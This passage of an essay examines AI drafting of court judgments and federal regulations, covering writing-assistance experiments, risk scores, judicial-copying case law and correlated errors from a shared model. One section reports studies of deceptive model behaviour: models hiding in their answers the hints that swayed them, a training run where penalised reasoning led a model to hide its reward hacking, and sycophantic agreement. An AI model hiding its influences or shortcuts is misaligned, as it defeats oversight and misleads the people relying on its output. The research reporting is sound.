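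### What editors leave alone

In the experiments with GPT-3, the assistant interrupted people who were still forming their thoughts, whereas a careful judge would decide first and then have AI write up the decision. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the judge's situation. Before any AI was involved, 1,501 British adults rated their agreement with political propositions, listed their reasons and wrote a full paragraph on each proposition. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then produced a paragraph from the participant's rating, notes or own text, and the participant edited it until it reflected their opinion.

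Participants changed the AI's paragraph only 23 percent of the time, and mostly in small ways. They preferred it to their own in 63 percent of cases. About half of those who preferred it said it expressed their opinion better than their own words had.

About 10,000 other people then read the paragraphs without knowing which ones were AI-assisted. They rated the writers of the AI-assisted paragraphs as 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale and 4.5 points more extreme in their politics. Most writers said they wouldn't want AI to make them look more extreme, but they had approved the text that did so. The distortion was strongest when the AI had only a rating to work from, but it persisted when the AI was given the writer's full paragraph to improve. Pop-up warnings about the problem did not make people edit more.

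The experiment shows a gap between writers' views and the text they approved, but it doesn't show that their views changed. In court, such a gap would matter even if AI never changed who won. Suppose a judge finds a case close, rules narrowly for the landlord, and has a model write the opinion. If the model has the same effect as in the experiment, the tenant will read an opinion that sounds more certain than the judge was, and the tenant's lawyer may advise against an appeal that had a fair chance. Röttger and colleagues also found that the AI made writers more alike and added the most confidence to those who had shown the least. In court, these effects would leave readers with fewer signs of a judge's doubts.

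Scientific abstracts are a better test than political paragraphs, which contain little to check. Only the writer of a political paragraph can say whether it is right. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Lee and colleagues (2026) took 45 computer-science papers from leading 2024 conferences and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write a new abstract for each from extracts of the paper. They gave 297 people with computer-science backgrounds the extracts and either these abstracts or the original human ones, and asked them to prepare the text for submission to an imaginary conference. Participants earned a $15 bonus if at least two of three expert reviewers accepted one of their abstracts, chosen at random. The editing software recorded every keystroke and blocked copying to prevent participants from giving the task to a chatbot.

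Authors who didn't know where their abstract came from changed about 245 characters if AI had written it, roughly a fifth less than the 310 they changed if a human had. They found the AI text more readable and treated it as closer to ready. The more readable they found a text, the less they changed it. How much they trusted AI or how often they used it made little difference.

Authors with doctorates, by contrast, edited the AI abstracts more heavily than the human ones, and the difference was statistically significant. Hazra and colleagues suggest that experience with academic writing helps people spot the peculiarities of AI prose, whereas less experienced authors mistake its fluency for quality.

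This offers some hope that senior judges will be harder to lull than interns, but the finding is about a subgroup and concerns style. The people with doctorates in this experiment had an hour for three abstracts and money at stake, while a judge with a crowded docket turns to AI partly because there isn't time for close editing. The legal professionals in Englich's experiment also had expertise, and the dice they rolled still influenced their sentencing decisions.

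The lighter editing apparently did no harm in this study. Reviewers accepted 71 percent of the edited AI abstracts and 73 percent of the edited human ones, a difference well within chance. If an AI draft is already good, changing less of it is a reasonable use of time. But Hazra and colleagues had checked the extracts behind the abstracts for accuracy, so there were probably few factual errors to find. The study shows that people change less of a fluent text, but it doesn't show whether they also miss more of its mistakes, which is what matters for a judgment. Testing that would require planting mistakes in the drafts.

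Hazra and colleagues told some authors whether a person or an AI had written the abstract they were editing. The AI label didn't increase editing. Authors who knew that the text came from an AI changed about 211 characters, slightly fewer than those who didn't know, though the difference could be chance. The human label reduced editing more clearly, from about 310 characters to 248. Hazra and colleagues read this as a kind of social restraint about rewriting a colleague's work.

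### Judges who receive AI advice

The largest body of research on judges and algorithms concerns risk scores. Before a judge decides whether to release a defendant, software uses facts such as age and criminal record to estimate how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or commit another offence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed this mostly American research in *Man and Machine* and concluded that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial release and sentencing decisions.

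The strongest study in Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review is the first randomised field trial, which had a sample of 1,891. It tested the Public Safety Assessment, a score built from nine factors. Judges who saw the score followed its recommendation 70 percent of the time. Their rates of wrongly detaining and wrongly releasing people did not differ significantly from those of judges who didn't see it. The review also covers an observational study by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac of a sentencing tool in Virginia. The influence of the tool's recommendations shrank over the years, the opposite of what one would expect if judges were growing dependent on it. Several studies found that judges often overrode the software. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think this should ease fears of automation bias in the courts.

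This evidence should ease the worry somewhat, but the null result from the field trial concerns accuracy. If the score led some judges to better decisions and others to worse ones, error rates could stay level even though the outcomes changed for many defendants. The 70 percent figure doesn't settle the matter either, because judges may have followed recommendations that they would have reached alone. The effects weren't all clearly modest, either. A pooled analysis of 22 observational studies found that risk tools cut the odds of incarceration by 37 percent, which would reduce a 50 percent rate to about 39 percent. More than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias, so the figure deserves little weight, but it doesn't suggest that judges ignore the software.

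Overriding the software can reflect good or bad judgment. In Virginia, judges who departed from the recommendation tended to give Black defendants longer sentences. A separate study of 62 judges found that some outperformed the algorithm, apparently because they picked out the right signals from information it lacked. Others did worse, for example because they detained people with out-of-state addresses, a poor predictor of misconduct. The better judges could outperform the algorithm only because they had the rest of the file.

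In laboratory experiments, laypeople vary a good deal in how far they follow a machine. In one experiment in Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review, people who predicted reoffending changed their answer in 7 percent of cases after they saw an algorithm's advice. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. They switched in about 33 percent of the trials in which the AI disagreed with them, even though they had already committed to an answer. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since the first counts all cases and the second only disagreements.

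Some people distrust and resist algorithms, a tendency psychologists call algorithm aversion. It tends to appear when a task calls for empathy or moral sense, while people lean toward algorithms when a task seems objective or statistical. Sentencing involves both. *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment* reanalyses experiments in which people acting as jurors received conflicting recommendations from a human judge and an AI system. Mitigating circumstances changed the sentences they chose, but the source of a recommendation made no significant difference. This is weak evidence of equal trust, since an experiment could easily miss a small preference for the judge, but it gives no sign of strong aversion.

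Professionals do express distrust of AI. Yu and Talwalkar (2025), in *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, interviewed 16 people in law, medicine, journalism and the public sector. One of the two from law said it had become "a little shameful" to use ChatGPT for legal work. A participant from the public sector said officials treat an AI recommendation as one more piece of information and are usually swayed more by personal stories and past experience. If that attitude is common, it may protect decisions, but only when the final decision-maker knows AI was involved. Several federal judges in Jaitley's survey didn't know what their staff did with AI. A judge will read a clerk's memo with the trust the clerk has earned, even if a model wrote most of it.

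Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026, *Courts of Tomorrow*) built JudgeGPT, a drafting assistant for Pakistan's trial courts that retrieves Pakistani statutes and rulings and answers from them. They randomly divided 1,559 judges, about half of the country's trial judges, into three groups. The first group received JudgeGPT and training in how to use it, the second received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the general course.

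Judges who received the training used JudgeGPT about four times as much as judges who got the tool with the general course. The researchers then compared districts by the share of judges who had received both the tool and the training. A district with the median share resolved 1,848 more cases a year than one with none, a gain of 6.3 percent over the average district. Judges mostly used the tool to clarify legal concepts and to support drafting. Judgments by judges who had the tool contained more text that software classified as AI-generated, so AI-generated text did reach the parties. Appeals fell slightly, and measures of writing quality improved slightly. Judges' language showed little sign of new bias for or against women or in favour of Muslims.

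For a country with fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, these are good results, and they are the best evidence that AI can help courts without an obvious loss of quality. They are weaker evidence on whether a draft changes a judge's mind. The experiment didn't assign judges drafts that favored one side or the other, so it can't show whether a JudgeGPT draft ever led a judge to rule for a different party. A fall in appeals is also hard to interpret, because it could come from better judgments or from more convincing writing. People appeal when they think they can persuade a higher court that the judge was wrong, and the readers in Röttger's experiment found AI-assisted text clearer, more informative and more confident. A wrong decision written in that style might attract fewer appeals than it should.

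No published experiment seems to have compared judges who edited AI-drafted judgments with judges who wrote their own, or officials who edited AI-drafted regulations with officials who wrote their own. The lack of an experiment on regulations is more surprising, because the US Department of Transportation is already drafting rules with AI.

### From scores and essays to judgments

The evidence on risk scores and on posts about social media applies only in part to AI drafts of judgments.

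A judge receives a risk score along with the case file, can read it in seconds, and can easily ignore it. A judge who accepts the score still has to think of reasons. An AI draft already includes reasons, takes hours to replace, and may be the main way the judge learns the facts. I therefore expect judges to override drafts less often than scores. If so, the modest effects in Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review would be a poor guide to the influence of drafts.

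However, judges may see a score as scientific but a draft as a junior colleague's attempt, and American judges have long experience of rewriting their clerks' work.

The writing experiments, by contrast, probably exaggerate the effect. Their participants had a few minutes, no opposing lawyers and nothing to lose. Unaided writers in Jakesch's experiment split almost evenly on whether social media is good for society, so a small influence was enough to change which side some participants took. In many court cases, the law and the evidence clearly favour one side, and a judge would probably think a draft for the other side was wrong.

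The risk is therefore concentrated in close cases. Suppose, for illustration, that a tenth of a court's cases are close and that a slanted draft changes the result in a tenth of those, about the size of the shift in Jakesch's survey. One case in a hundred would then have a different winner. Nobody could detect this from appeal statistics or from the opinions, because in a close case a competent judge could have written an opinion for either side.

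Some conclusions don't depend on the size of the effect. Even heavy editing doesn't show that a judge reached the result independently, because Bhat's participants rewrote suggestions in their own words and kept the ideas. A judge's sincere denial of influence doesn't show this either. Order also seems to matter in at least one respect. Someone who works out a view before seeing the draft has at least formed that view without its influence, even if they then approve a text that misstates it.

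We don't know whether an AI draft is worse in these respects than a clerk's draft. Jakesch and colleagues compared AI help with no help, so a persuasive human co-author might have changed people's views just as much. Only Hazra and colleagues compared AI drafts with human ones, and they measured how much people edited, not what they came to believe.

An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would give a few hundred judges the same file from a close case, along with a draft ruling for the plaintiff, a draft ruling for the defendant, or no draft. Clerks would write half of the drafts and a model the other half. Researchers could adapt the anchoring index by taking the share of judges who rule for the plaintiff after reading the draft for the plaintiff and subtracting the share who do so after reading the draft for the defendant. An index of 0 would mean that the judges who say they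 only edit are right, while an index of 1 would mean that the draft decides the case.

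## Whether it matters who wrote the reasons

Suppose an AI draft tipped a close case, and the resulting opinion cites real precedents, answers both sides' arguments and survives an appeal. Whether the loser has a complaint depends on what makes reasons good. On the text view, reasons are judged only by what the opinion says, so it doesn't matter who or what wrote it. On the process view, the reasons must be the ones on which an accountable person actually decided, so even a well-argued opinion is defective if it describes reasoning that the person who signed it never did.

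### The case that hidden drafting is harmless

Judges and officials have long signed text that other people wrote. Law clerks draft many American judicial opinions, and agency staff draft the long regulations that cabinet secretaries issue. Opinions don't identify which paragraphs a clerk wrote, and few people would call this fraud. If the losing party has no right to know that a recent law graduate wrote the analysis, it is hard to see why they should have a right to know that a language model did.

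Most readers, including losing parties, appeals courts and later litigants, can also use an opinion without knowing who drafted it. A bad argument is still bad if a judge agonised over it. The judge who signs an opinion remains responsible for it even when the drafter is hidden, and is the one the higher court reverses if the opinion is wrong.

Time is also a constraint. Canadian Lawyer's *Licence to copy?* reports that Beverley McLachlin, then Canada's chief justice, wrote in a 2013 ruling on judicial copying that "judges are busy" and that judges who recast every proposition in their own finely crafted prose belong to an ideal world. In an overloaded court, the realistic alternative to an AI-drafted opinion may be a one-sentence order. However, ten fluent pages might mislead readers about how much thought lay behind them, while a one-sentence order doesn't.

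Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, makes a more careful case for AI drafting. Ascher, a lawyer at the advocacy group Governing for Impact, compares language models to law clerks, junior attorneys and research assistants, who are informed and diligent but sometimes get things wrong. Officials may rubber-stamp a model's work, but Ascher argues that this risk exists wherever senior people delegate, and that agencies should therefore manage models roughly as they manage junior staff.

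Ascher's proposal includes a condition that the text view lacks. Officials should not use a model's output when checking it would take as much effort as doing the work themselves. An agency lawyer can check whether a model has read one precedent correctly, but would struggle to check its conclusion that a rule is consistent with every relevant precedent. So even on this friendly account, the text must be good and somebody must have tested it.

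### Writing as part of deciding

In *Use Cases, Humans in the Loop, and Other Sleights of Hand*, Dooling argues that officials with a legal duty to give reasons breach it if they have a machine draft them, because writing is how officials find out whether their reasons hold up. She writes, "If you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking." She thinks the duty rules out even editing someone else's draft, since a busy official will be tempted to accept its framing.

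Dooling treats a regulation as the work of the whole agency, so the agency's head doesn't have to write it personally. Career staff may write it because their thinking is part of the agency's thinking. Contractors, lobbyists and AI systems are outside the agency, so their drafts don't count as the agency's work.

The argument is weakest where it distinguishes staff drafting from machine drafting. If staff drafting counts because staff have worked on the problem for months and argued about it, then an official who did all that and used a model only to turn detailed notes into paragraphs seems to have done the thinking too. Dooling would presumably answer that the official had not yet found out which of the notes were wrong. The evidence for this psychological claim, such as Oldfather's review and Bhat's writing experiment, is decent but incomplete. Nobody has shown that careful editing always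 misses the errors that writing would have exposed.

Another contributor to Notice & Comment, the blog that published Dooling's post, concedes that human drafting has a similar problem. Some scholars think agencies grow so attached to their proposals that they never sincerely consider the public's comments. Even so, an official who has to write out a defence of a fixed position may find it hard to justify and change course, and an AI first draft could remove that last chance to reconsider.

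The process view has support in legal theory as well as psychology. Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, argued in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978) that courts differ from elections and negotiations in how the affected people take part. In court, they present evidence and arguments to someone who must base the decision on them. Without a reasoned opinion, Fuller thought, the parties have to take it on faith that their participation was real. An AI model given the briefs can write an opinion that discusses every argument in them, whether or not the judge read any. Even if the judge did read them and the parties' participation was real, the opinion is no longer good evidence of it.

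The American political philosopher John Rawls's standard of "public reason" is more permissive of AI drafting because it concerns the content of political justification. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997), he held that officials should justify their use of power with reasons that they sincerely think sufficient and that they reasonably think other citizens could accept. He did not require them to have found those reasons themselves. A judge who studies an opinion drafted by a model and comes to believe its argument would meet this standard, but one who only skims it would not, because nobody can sincerely believe an argument they haven't understood.

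For agencies, expertise matters as much as sincerity. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) describes agencies whose staff could not explain what their own software had decided. Legislatures give agencies power because agencies are supposed to have knowledge and judgment that legislatures lack. An agency that hands the judgment to a system it doesn't understand loses the justification for its power. The US Department of Transportation's plan to get a draft rule from Gemini in 20 minutes is open to this objection, because if a general-purpose chatbot can supply the reasoning, Congress has little need for the department's expertise.

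Calo and Citron's argument would lose force if the software became good enough. John Danaher, an Irish legal philosopher, considers that possibility in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), whose title refers to rule by algorithm. He worries that people will accept systems they can neither understand nor take part in because the results are better. On his account, good outcomes don't make a decision legitimate if the people subject to it can't follow how anyone reached it. An AI-drafted opinion in plain English may be easy to follow, but it meets Danaher's standard only if it describes how the decision was reached.

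Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, makes the argument most relevant to secrecy. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024), he argues that members of a political community must be able to determine whether power over them is exercised legitimately and with proper authority. The powerful therefore owe the whole community, not just the person affected, an explanation of their decisions, including the computational tools behind them. Applied to courts, this creates a problem for careful judges too. If judges don't disclose how they use AI, citizens can't tell an opinion in which a model only fixed commas from one in which it picked the winner, so the careful judge's opinion gives them no more assurance than the other.

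None of these theorists asks who wrote the reasons. A judge who could defend every step of an AI-drafted opinion under questioning, without consulting the model, would probably satisfy Fuller and Rawls, but Lazar would still ask how anyone outside the judge's chambers could know that the judge was able to do this.

### What courts have done about borrowed drafts

Appeals courts have faced a version of this question for decades, because trial judges sometimes copy their reasons from the winning side's lawyers. The appeals courts' answers fall between the two views.

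The leading American case is the Supreme Court's *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985). Phyllis Anderson had applied to be the city's recreation director, and the trial judge found that the city had turned her down because she was a woman. He explained his decision in a short memorandum, then asked her lawyer to write proposed findings that expanded on it. The city had a chance to object, and the judge's final findings differed from the lawyer's draft. The appeals court thought this way of preparing an opinion justified extra scrutiny, and it reversed his decision.

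The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed and restored Anderson's victory. It held that even findings a judge adopts word for word are the court's own, and that an appeals court may overturn them only if they are clearly erroneous. The justices did criticise the practice, warning that a lawyer who already knows the judge has decided in the client's favour is liable to overreach and exaggerate. That warning fits a language model told to write an opinion for the defendant, although a model has no client and overstates the case only because the user asked for one side.

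Other appeals courts followed *Anderson*, with some reluctance. The Seventh Circuit, in *X-Cel, Inc., Matter of*, noted its own past criticism of the practice but concluded that *Anderson* did not allow it to apply a stricter standard. Alexi's *Can a judge reverse a finding made by the successful litigant* reproduces a 1986 Ninth Circuit ruling about a trial judge who had scrutinised and corrected the winner's draft findings almost three years after hearing the case. After that long, a judge is checking the draft against a faded memory, which may well be less vivid than the draft.

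*Anderson* concerned findings of fact, but in *Bright v. Westmoreland* (Nygaard, 2004) the trial judge had borrowed a whole legal opinion. John Bright had sued a Pennsylvania county and others after his daughter Annette was murdered. The judge indicated at a conference that he planned to dismiss the suit and asked the defendants' lawyers for a joint statement of position. They sent a proposed opinion, and he issued it almost unchanged. The Third Circuit reversed. Kerr's *Ouch!* reproduces the passage in which the court called opinions "tangible proof to the litigants that the judge actively wrestled with their claims". 271 Patent Blog's *Judicial Plagiarism?* (2004) quotes the court's conclusion that it could not "condone the practice".

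This is close to a pure process view, since the court didn't need to find a flaw in the borrowed reasoning. It is a little awkward coming from the Third Circuit, which makes heavy use of single-sentence orders. But the positions are compatible if the court objected to a false impression that the judge had worked through the issues, because a one-line order doesn't give that impression.

After the reversal, the trial court ruled against Bright again and the Third Circuit affirmed on the second appeal, according to Litigation and Trial (2008), a lawyer's blog. The blogger sees little wrong with copying, since a judge who adopts words that a lawyer agonised over may simply have found them right. On the text view, two years of the *Bright* litigation were wasted. On the process view, Bright was entitled to have a judge work through his case even if he was always going to lose.

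The U.S. Supreme Court returned to the subject in *Jefferson v. Upton* (2010). Lawrence Jefferson, sentenced to death in Georgia, argued that his trial lawyers had failed to investigate a childhood head injury. The state judge who rejected this claim had privately asked the state's lawyers to write the order, without telling Jefferson's lawyers, and had signed it unchanged. The order described testimony from someone who had never testified. The justices noted that *Anderson* had not dealt with a judge who solicits a draft in private, gives the other side no chance to criticise it, or adopts findings that suggest the judge never read them. They sent the case back for the lower courts to decide whether the findings deserved the deference that federal courts normally give to state courts.

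An undisclosed AI draft nearly always has the features that troubled the justices about secrecy. The judge obtains it in private, and neither party can criticise it. A fabricated citation resembles the phantom witness, because it suggests that nobody checked the draft. The analogy has limits, since the state's lawyers were Jefferson's opponents, while a software company usually has no stake in the case.

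In *Crinion v. IG Markets* (2013), a spread-betting firm had successfully sued two customers for their losses, and the customers took the case to England's Court of Appeal. About 94 percent of the words in the judgment against them came from the firm's closing submissions, and the file's properties still listed the firm's barrister as its author. Lord Justice Underhill called this thoroughly bad practice, and Sir Stephen Sedley observed that information technology had made such copying "seductively easy" and just as easy to expose. The court still dismissed the appeal because it was satisfied that the judge had dealt with the customers' main points. The copying came to light because the customers could compare the judgment with the firm's submissions, but they would have had no original to compare if an AI had drafted it.

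### The Canadian test

The fullest treatment of the question came the same month, in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital and Health Center et al* (2013). Eric Cojocaru suffered brain damage at birth, and after a 30-day trial the judge awarded $4 million against a hospital, a nurse and three doctors. According to York University's *Supreme Court of Canada condones copying in Cojocaru* (2013), the judge had copied 321 of his judgment's 368 paragraphs almost word for word from the plaintiffs' closing submissions without saying so. Forty were his own and seven were a mixture. The provincial appeals court voted two to one to order a new trial.

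The Supreme Court overturned that order. It treated the complaint as a question of fair process, separate from whether the judgment was right. Courts presume that judges keep their oath, and a party who challenges a copied judgment must rebut that presumption with cogent evidence. The test is whether a reasonable person who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that the judge had failed to consider the issues and decide them independently and impartially.

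So the worry about copying, McLachlin wrote, isn't the copying itself but that it may be evidence that the reasons "do not reflect the judge's thinking". Acknowledging the source wouldn't remove that worry, because a judge can credit every borrowed paragraph without having thought about any of them. BC Injury Law's *The Long Tradition of Judicial Copying* also quotes her view that putting reasons into their own words helps judges come to grips with the issues, and that this is the best practice in a complex case with disputed facts. But neglecting best practice isn't enough on its own to overturn a judgment on appeal. In effect, McLachlin accepts Dooling's premise about writing but doesn't make it a rule.

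The trial judge passed the test because he had rejected some of the plaintiffs' key submissions and had written his conclusions himself. But the Supreme Court then reviewed the merits and cleared four of the five defendants, mostly because nothing connected their alleged negligence to Eric's injury. It treated the missing analysis of causation as an error of substance, not a sign of unfair process. That reading is generous, because a judge who copied the plaintiffs' case without thinking hard about it would be likely to make that kind of mistake.

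In *Cojocaru*, the court answered a question about process mainly from the text of the judgment. That worked tolerably well when the source was a brief that both sides had read. The defendants could count the copied paragraphs, and the court could see where the judge had departed from the plaintiffs' argument. The defendants had also had a chance to answer that argument at trial. When a model writes the draft, the parties may not see its argument until they read the judgment.

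The test could still apply to AI, because it asks what a reasonable person who knew all the relevant facts would think. If the judge had prompted an AI for an opinion in the hospital's favour before reading the evidence, that would surely be a relevant fact. But the challenger bears the burden of proof and usually has no access to the drafting record, so the presumption would protect nearly every judge who did not disclose using AI. Courts developed these rules for copying that an opponent could detect, and they have only begun to apply them to AI text.

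### Why a model is not quite a clerk

The best argument for leaving judges alone is that using a language model is like using a clerk, so the differences between the two matter. A judge hires a clerk after reading their work and interviewing them, and learns over a year where the clerk tends to go wrong. The clerk may have sat through the hearing. Clerks must keep confidences and stay out of cases in which they have an interest, and they have professional reputations to protect. A language model's vendor decides how to train it and when to replace it, and a judge may not notice the change. The vendor may also have lawsuits before the same court.

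A good clerk will also push back when a judge asks for an opinion whose reasoning doesn't hold up, and will explain why. Models tend to agree. Ascher notes that they adapt to the views they infer from a user and will probably produce weak but plausible arguments on request, though Claude Sonnet 4.6, when told to be candid, generally declines to make plainly wrong legal arguments. That safeguard does little in a close case, where neither side's argument is plainly wrong.

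Clerks have faults too. They have political views, they get tired, and some flatter the judge. A judge can also test a model in ways that would be absurd with a person, by asking for the opposite result and by repeating the question twenty times to see whether the answer holds. Ascher recommends repeated prompting because varying answers reveal uncertainty that a single answer would hide. A judge who did this routinely might learn more about how close a case was than any clerk could tell them. Only judges who run these tests gain this advantage, and those who use AI to save time are the least likely to run them.

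The most important difference between a clerk and a model appears when the judge asks why a draft left out a precedent. The clerk can usually remember the reason, while the model generates new text that may have little to do with what produced the draft. Researchers study a related problem in chain-of-thought, the reasoning a model writes before its final answer. They call this reasoning faithful if it mentions what actually influenced the answer.

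*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 models with publicly available weights on 498 multiple-choice questions, some of which included hints, such as a suggestion that the user favoured a particular answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model admitted this between 39.7 and 89.9 percent of the time, depending on the model. The average was 53.9 percent for hints that appealed to someone's opinion. A keyword count found that models mentioned the hint in their private reasoning about 87.5 percent of the time, but in their final answers only about 28.6 percent of the time.

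Young thinks this gap suggests that models recognise the influence and suppress it. The gap may instead exist because final answers are shorter and nobody had asked the models to list their influences. Keyword counts are also a crude measure. Either way, if the prompt assumes its conclusion, as Rodriguez's did in the Texas election case, the judge will receive a draft that gives legal grounds for that conclusion and probably doesn't mention the assumption.

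The problem also occurs without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a paper on explanations of model behaviour, cites work by Arcuschin and colleagues in which leading models sometimes answered yes both when asked whether X was greater than Y and whether Y was greater than X. At least one answer must be wrong, but a reader who saw only one could not tell whether it was wrong.

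Training can make the written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) described a training run in which developers mistakenly penalised a model for what it wrote about reward hacking in its reasoning. Reward hacking means taking shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly. Cheng (2026) quotes the figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent, while features of the solutions that indicate hacking became 26 percent more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run without the penalty, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before.

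This was a small run and not part of any product. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give it as a reason why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Applying it to institutions that must give reasons is an extrapolation, but a natural one. Suppose a company trains a legal drafting model on lawyers' ratings of finished opinions, and lawyers mark down drafts that mention awkward influences, such as a hint in the prompt about which side should win. The model could learn to stop mentioning these influences while still being swayed by them.

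Human judges also publish reasons that omit what moved them, as the Legal Realists complained. The Realists could at least assume that the judge knew more than the opinion disclosed. When a model drafts the opinion, the judge may know no more than the reader about what led to the result. The argument in the draft may still be valid, and the judge can check it line by line, but the draft doesn't give a reliable account of why the model proposed that result. The reasons in the opinion will therefore be the reasons for the decision only if the judge has independently found them convincing.

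### One model behind many signatures

A popular model's blind spots could affect every institution that uses it, whereas a clerk's affect one judge for a year or two. According to the Center for Progressive Reform's *FAR from the APA*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reportedly used SweetREX, the Gemini-based tool that DOGE also pitched to the housing department, to write all of its deregulations. The Department of Transportation also drafts with Gemini. These agencies regulate different things, but if Gemini tends to underrate a certain kind of evidence, they may all do the same.

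Some simple statistics show why this matters. Imagine N courts, each with an error: say, the number of months by which its average sentence for burglary differs from the correct one. Let the errors average out to zero in the long run and have variance s², so that s is the size of a typical error. Let r be the correlation between any two courts' errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. To find the variance of the average error, add up the N variances and the N(N − 1) covariances, each equal to rs², and divide by N²:

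variance of the average = [Ns² + N(N − 1)rs²] / N² = s² × (r + (1 − r)/N)

With 100 courts and unrelated errors, the variance of the average error is 0.01s², because harsh and lenient courts nearly cancel out. With a correlation of r = 0.3 between the courts' errors, it is 0.307s², about 31 times as much. If a typical court is off by four months, the system as a whole is typically off by 0.4 months in the first case and 2.2 in the second.

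Adding more courts hardly helps, because the (1 − r)/N term shrinks as N grows but the r term, which comes from whatever the courts have in common, stays the same. With r = 0.3, a thousand courts would do barely better than a hundred, and a hundred would do about as well as three independent ones.

Nobody has measured r for courts or agencies that share a model, so 0.3 is only an illustration. Judges' errors are already correlated without a shared model, because judges attend similar law schools, read the same precedents and share the prejudices of their time. If that correlation is 0.1, the variance for 100 courts is already 0.109s², and a rise to 0.3 would nearly triple it instead of multiplying it by 31. Different prompts, different vendors and serious editing would keep r lower.

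A shared model might also reduce s, making each court a bit more accurate. Defendants care about the error in their own case, not the national average. If one burglar gets a year too much and another a year too little, the average is right but both sentences are wrong. So a shared model could benefit most defendants even as it made the courts' remaining errors more alike. Whether that is a good trade depends partly on how well institutions can notice and correct an error they all share.

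Courts are likely to be bad at catching errors that come from a shared AI model, because they find many errors through disagreement. The U.S. Supreme Court often takes a case because federal appeals courts have split on the question. If the appeals courts draft with the same model and lean the same way, there may be no split to resolve. An appeal also protects the losing party less if the higher court's staff run the briefs through the model that drafted the ruling below.

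Peer review depends on disagreement even more directly, since editors ask several referees in case one is wrong. If three referees' errors are unrelated, the variance of their average verdict is a third of a single referee's. If all three paste the paper into the same chatbot and the correlation between their errors rises to 0.9, the variance of the average is 93 percent of a single referee's. The editor then has three reports under three names that together are only slightly more reliable than one.

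## What American administrative law requires of an agency's reasons

A federal agency that issues a regulation must publish its proposal, answer objections and explain the result, and once someone sues, it must give the court the material it had before it. A challenger therefore seems better placed than a litigant who suspects that a judge signed an AI draft, who has almost no way to find out how the judge produced the opinion. But American courts have spent most of a century protecting officials from questions about how they reached their decisions, and those protections now help to hide the use of language models.

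### From proposal to lawsuit

Section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act sets out the sequence of proposal, public comments and explained final rule, which lawyers call notice-and-comment rulemaking. In the National Archives' text, the proposal must also cite the agency's legal authority and give either the rule's terms or the issues involved. The agency may issue the final rule only "after consideration of the relevant matter presented". Section 553 exempts some rules, such as those on grants and benefits, and lets an agency skip the comments if it has good cause and explains why.

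The Act calls for a "concise" statement, but final rules often run to hundreds of pages (Ascher, 2026, *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*). Courts expect an agency to answer every significant comment and defend its choices, which it does in the preamble.

If someone sues, section 706, reproduced in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Scope of review* (2011), requires the court to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" and to decide questions of law itself. Courts often accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute under the *Chevron* doctrine, until the Supreme Court overruled it in 2024. Daniel Deacon reports in Notice & Comment that most of the 19 current and former career staff he interviewed, all of whom had written agencies' explanations, had stopped relying on *Chevron* years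 earlier. Because judges now interpret the statute themselves, it makes little difference to the court whether a lawyer or a model wrote the preamble's interpretation. Judges still defer to the agency's expertise on facts and policy, so a hidden AI draft could receive that deference even if no one at the agency had used their expertise.

Suppose an agency wants to repeal a rule that requires yearly inspections of gas boilers in apartment buildings. It publishes the proposal and receives 8,000 comments. A language model sorts them, drafts the replies and writes a 60-page preamble. Two staff members spend an afternoon correcting names and softening a few sentences, and the agency head signs. The agency doesn't mention the model in the Federal Register. A group of heating engineers had proposed in a comment that inspections take place every three years instead of not at all, and a tenants' association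 sues.

In *Ticking the Boxes*, Aida imagines a similar repeal at the housing department and points out that the public might think the process unusually good. A model can answer more comments individually than staff have time for, and readers would attribute the extra detail to the officials' care.

### The reasons given at the time

A court can uphold an agency's action only on the reasons the agency gave when it acted. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Supreme Court reviewed a Securities and Exchange Commission order that barred a utility company's managers from profiting from shares they had bought during the company's reorganisation. The Commission had relied on what it took to be the courts' own rules about fiduciaries, people whom the law obliges to put others' interests first. The Court found that those rules didn't require the ban. The Commission might have had other good grounds,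 but the Court refused to uphold the order because the Commission hadn't relied on them.

Once the head of the agency signs the boiler repeal, the reasons in the AI draft become the agency's reasons. If the preamble misreads a study of carbon monoxide poisonings, *Chenery* bars government lawyers from defending the repeal in court with a better argument they thought of later.

Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, read *Chenery* more broadly. The case requires an agency to disclose the grounds on which it acted, and they argue that Congress expected officials to arrive at those grounds by reasoning through the problem. On this reading, a preamble that nobody at the agency thought through states grounds on which nobody acted. This fits the wording of the opinion, but when judges apply *Chenery*, they compare the agency's published reasons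 with what its lawyers say later, and don't normally examine what the drafters were thinking.

After losing in 1943, the Commission reached the same result, this time citing its experience with reorganisations, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision in 1947. A challenger who wins a *Chenery* argument may therefore get only a better explanation of the same decision.

### What the explanation has to cover

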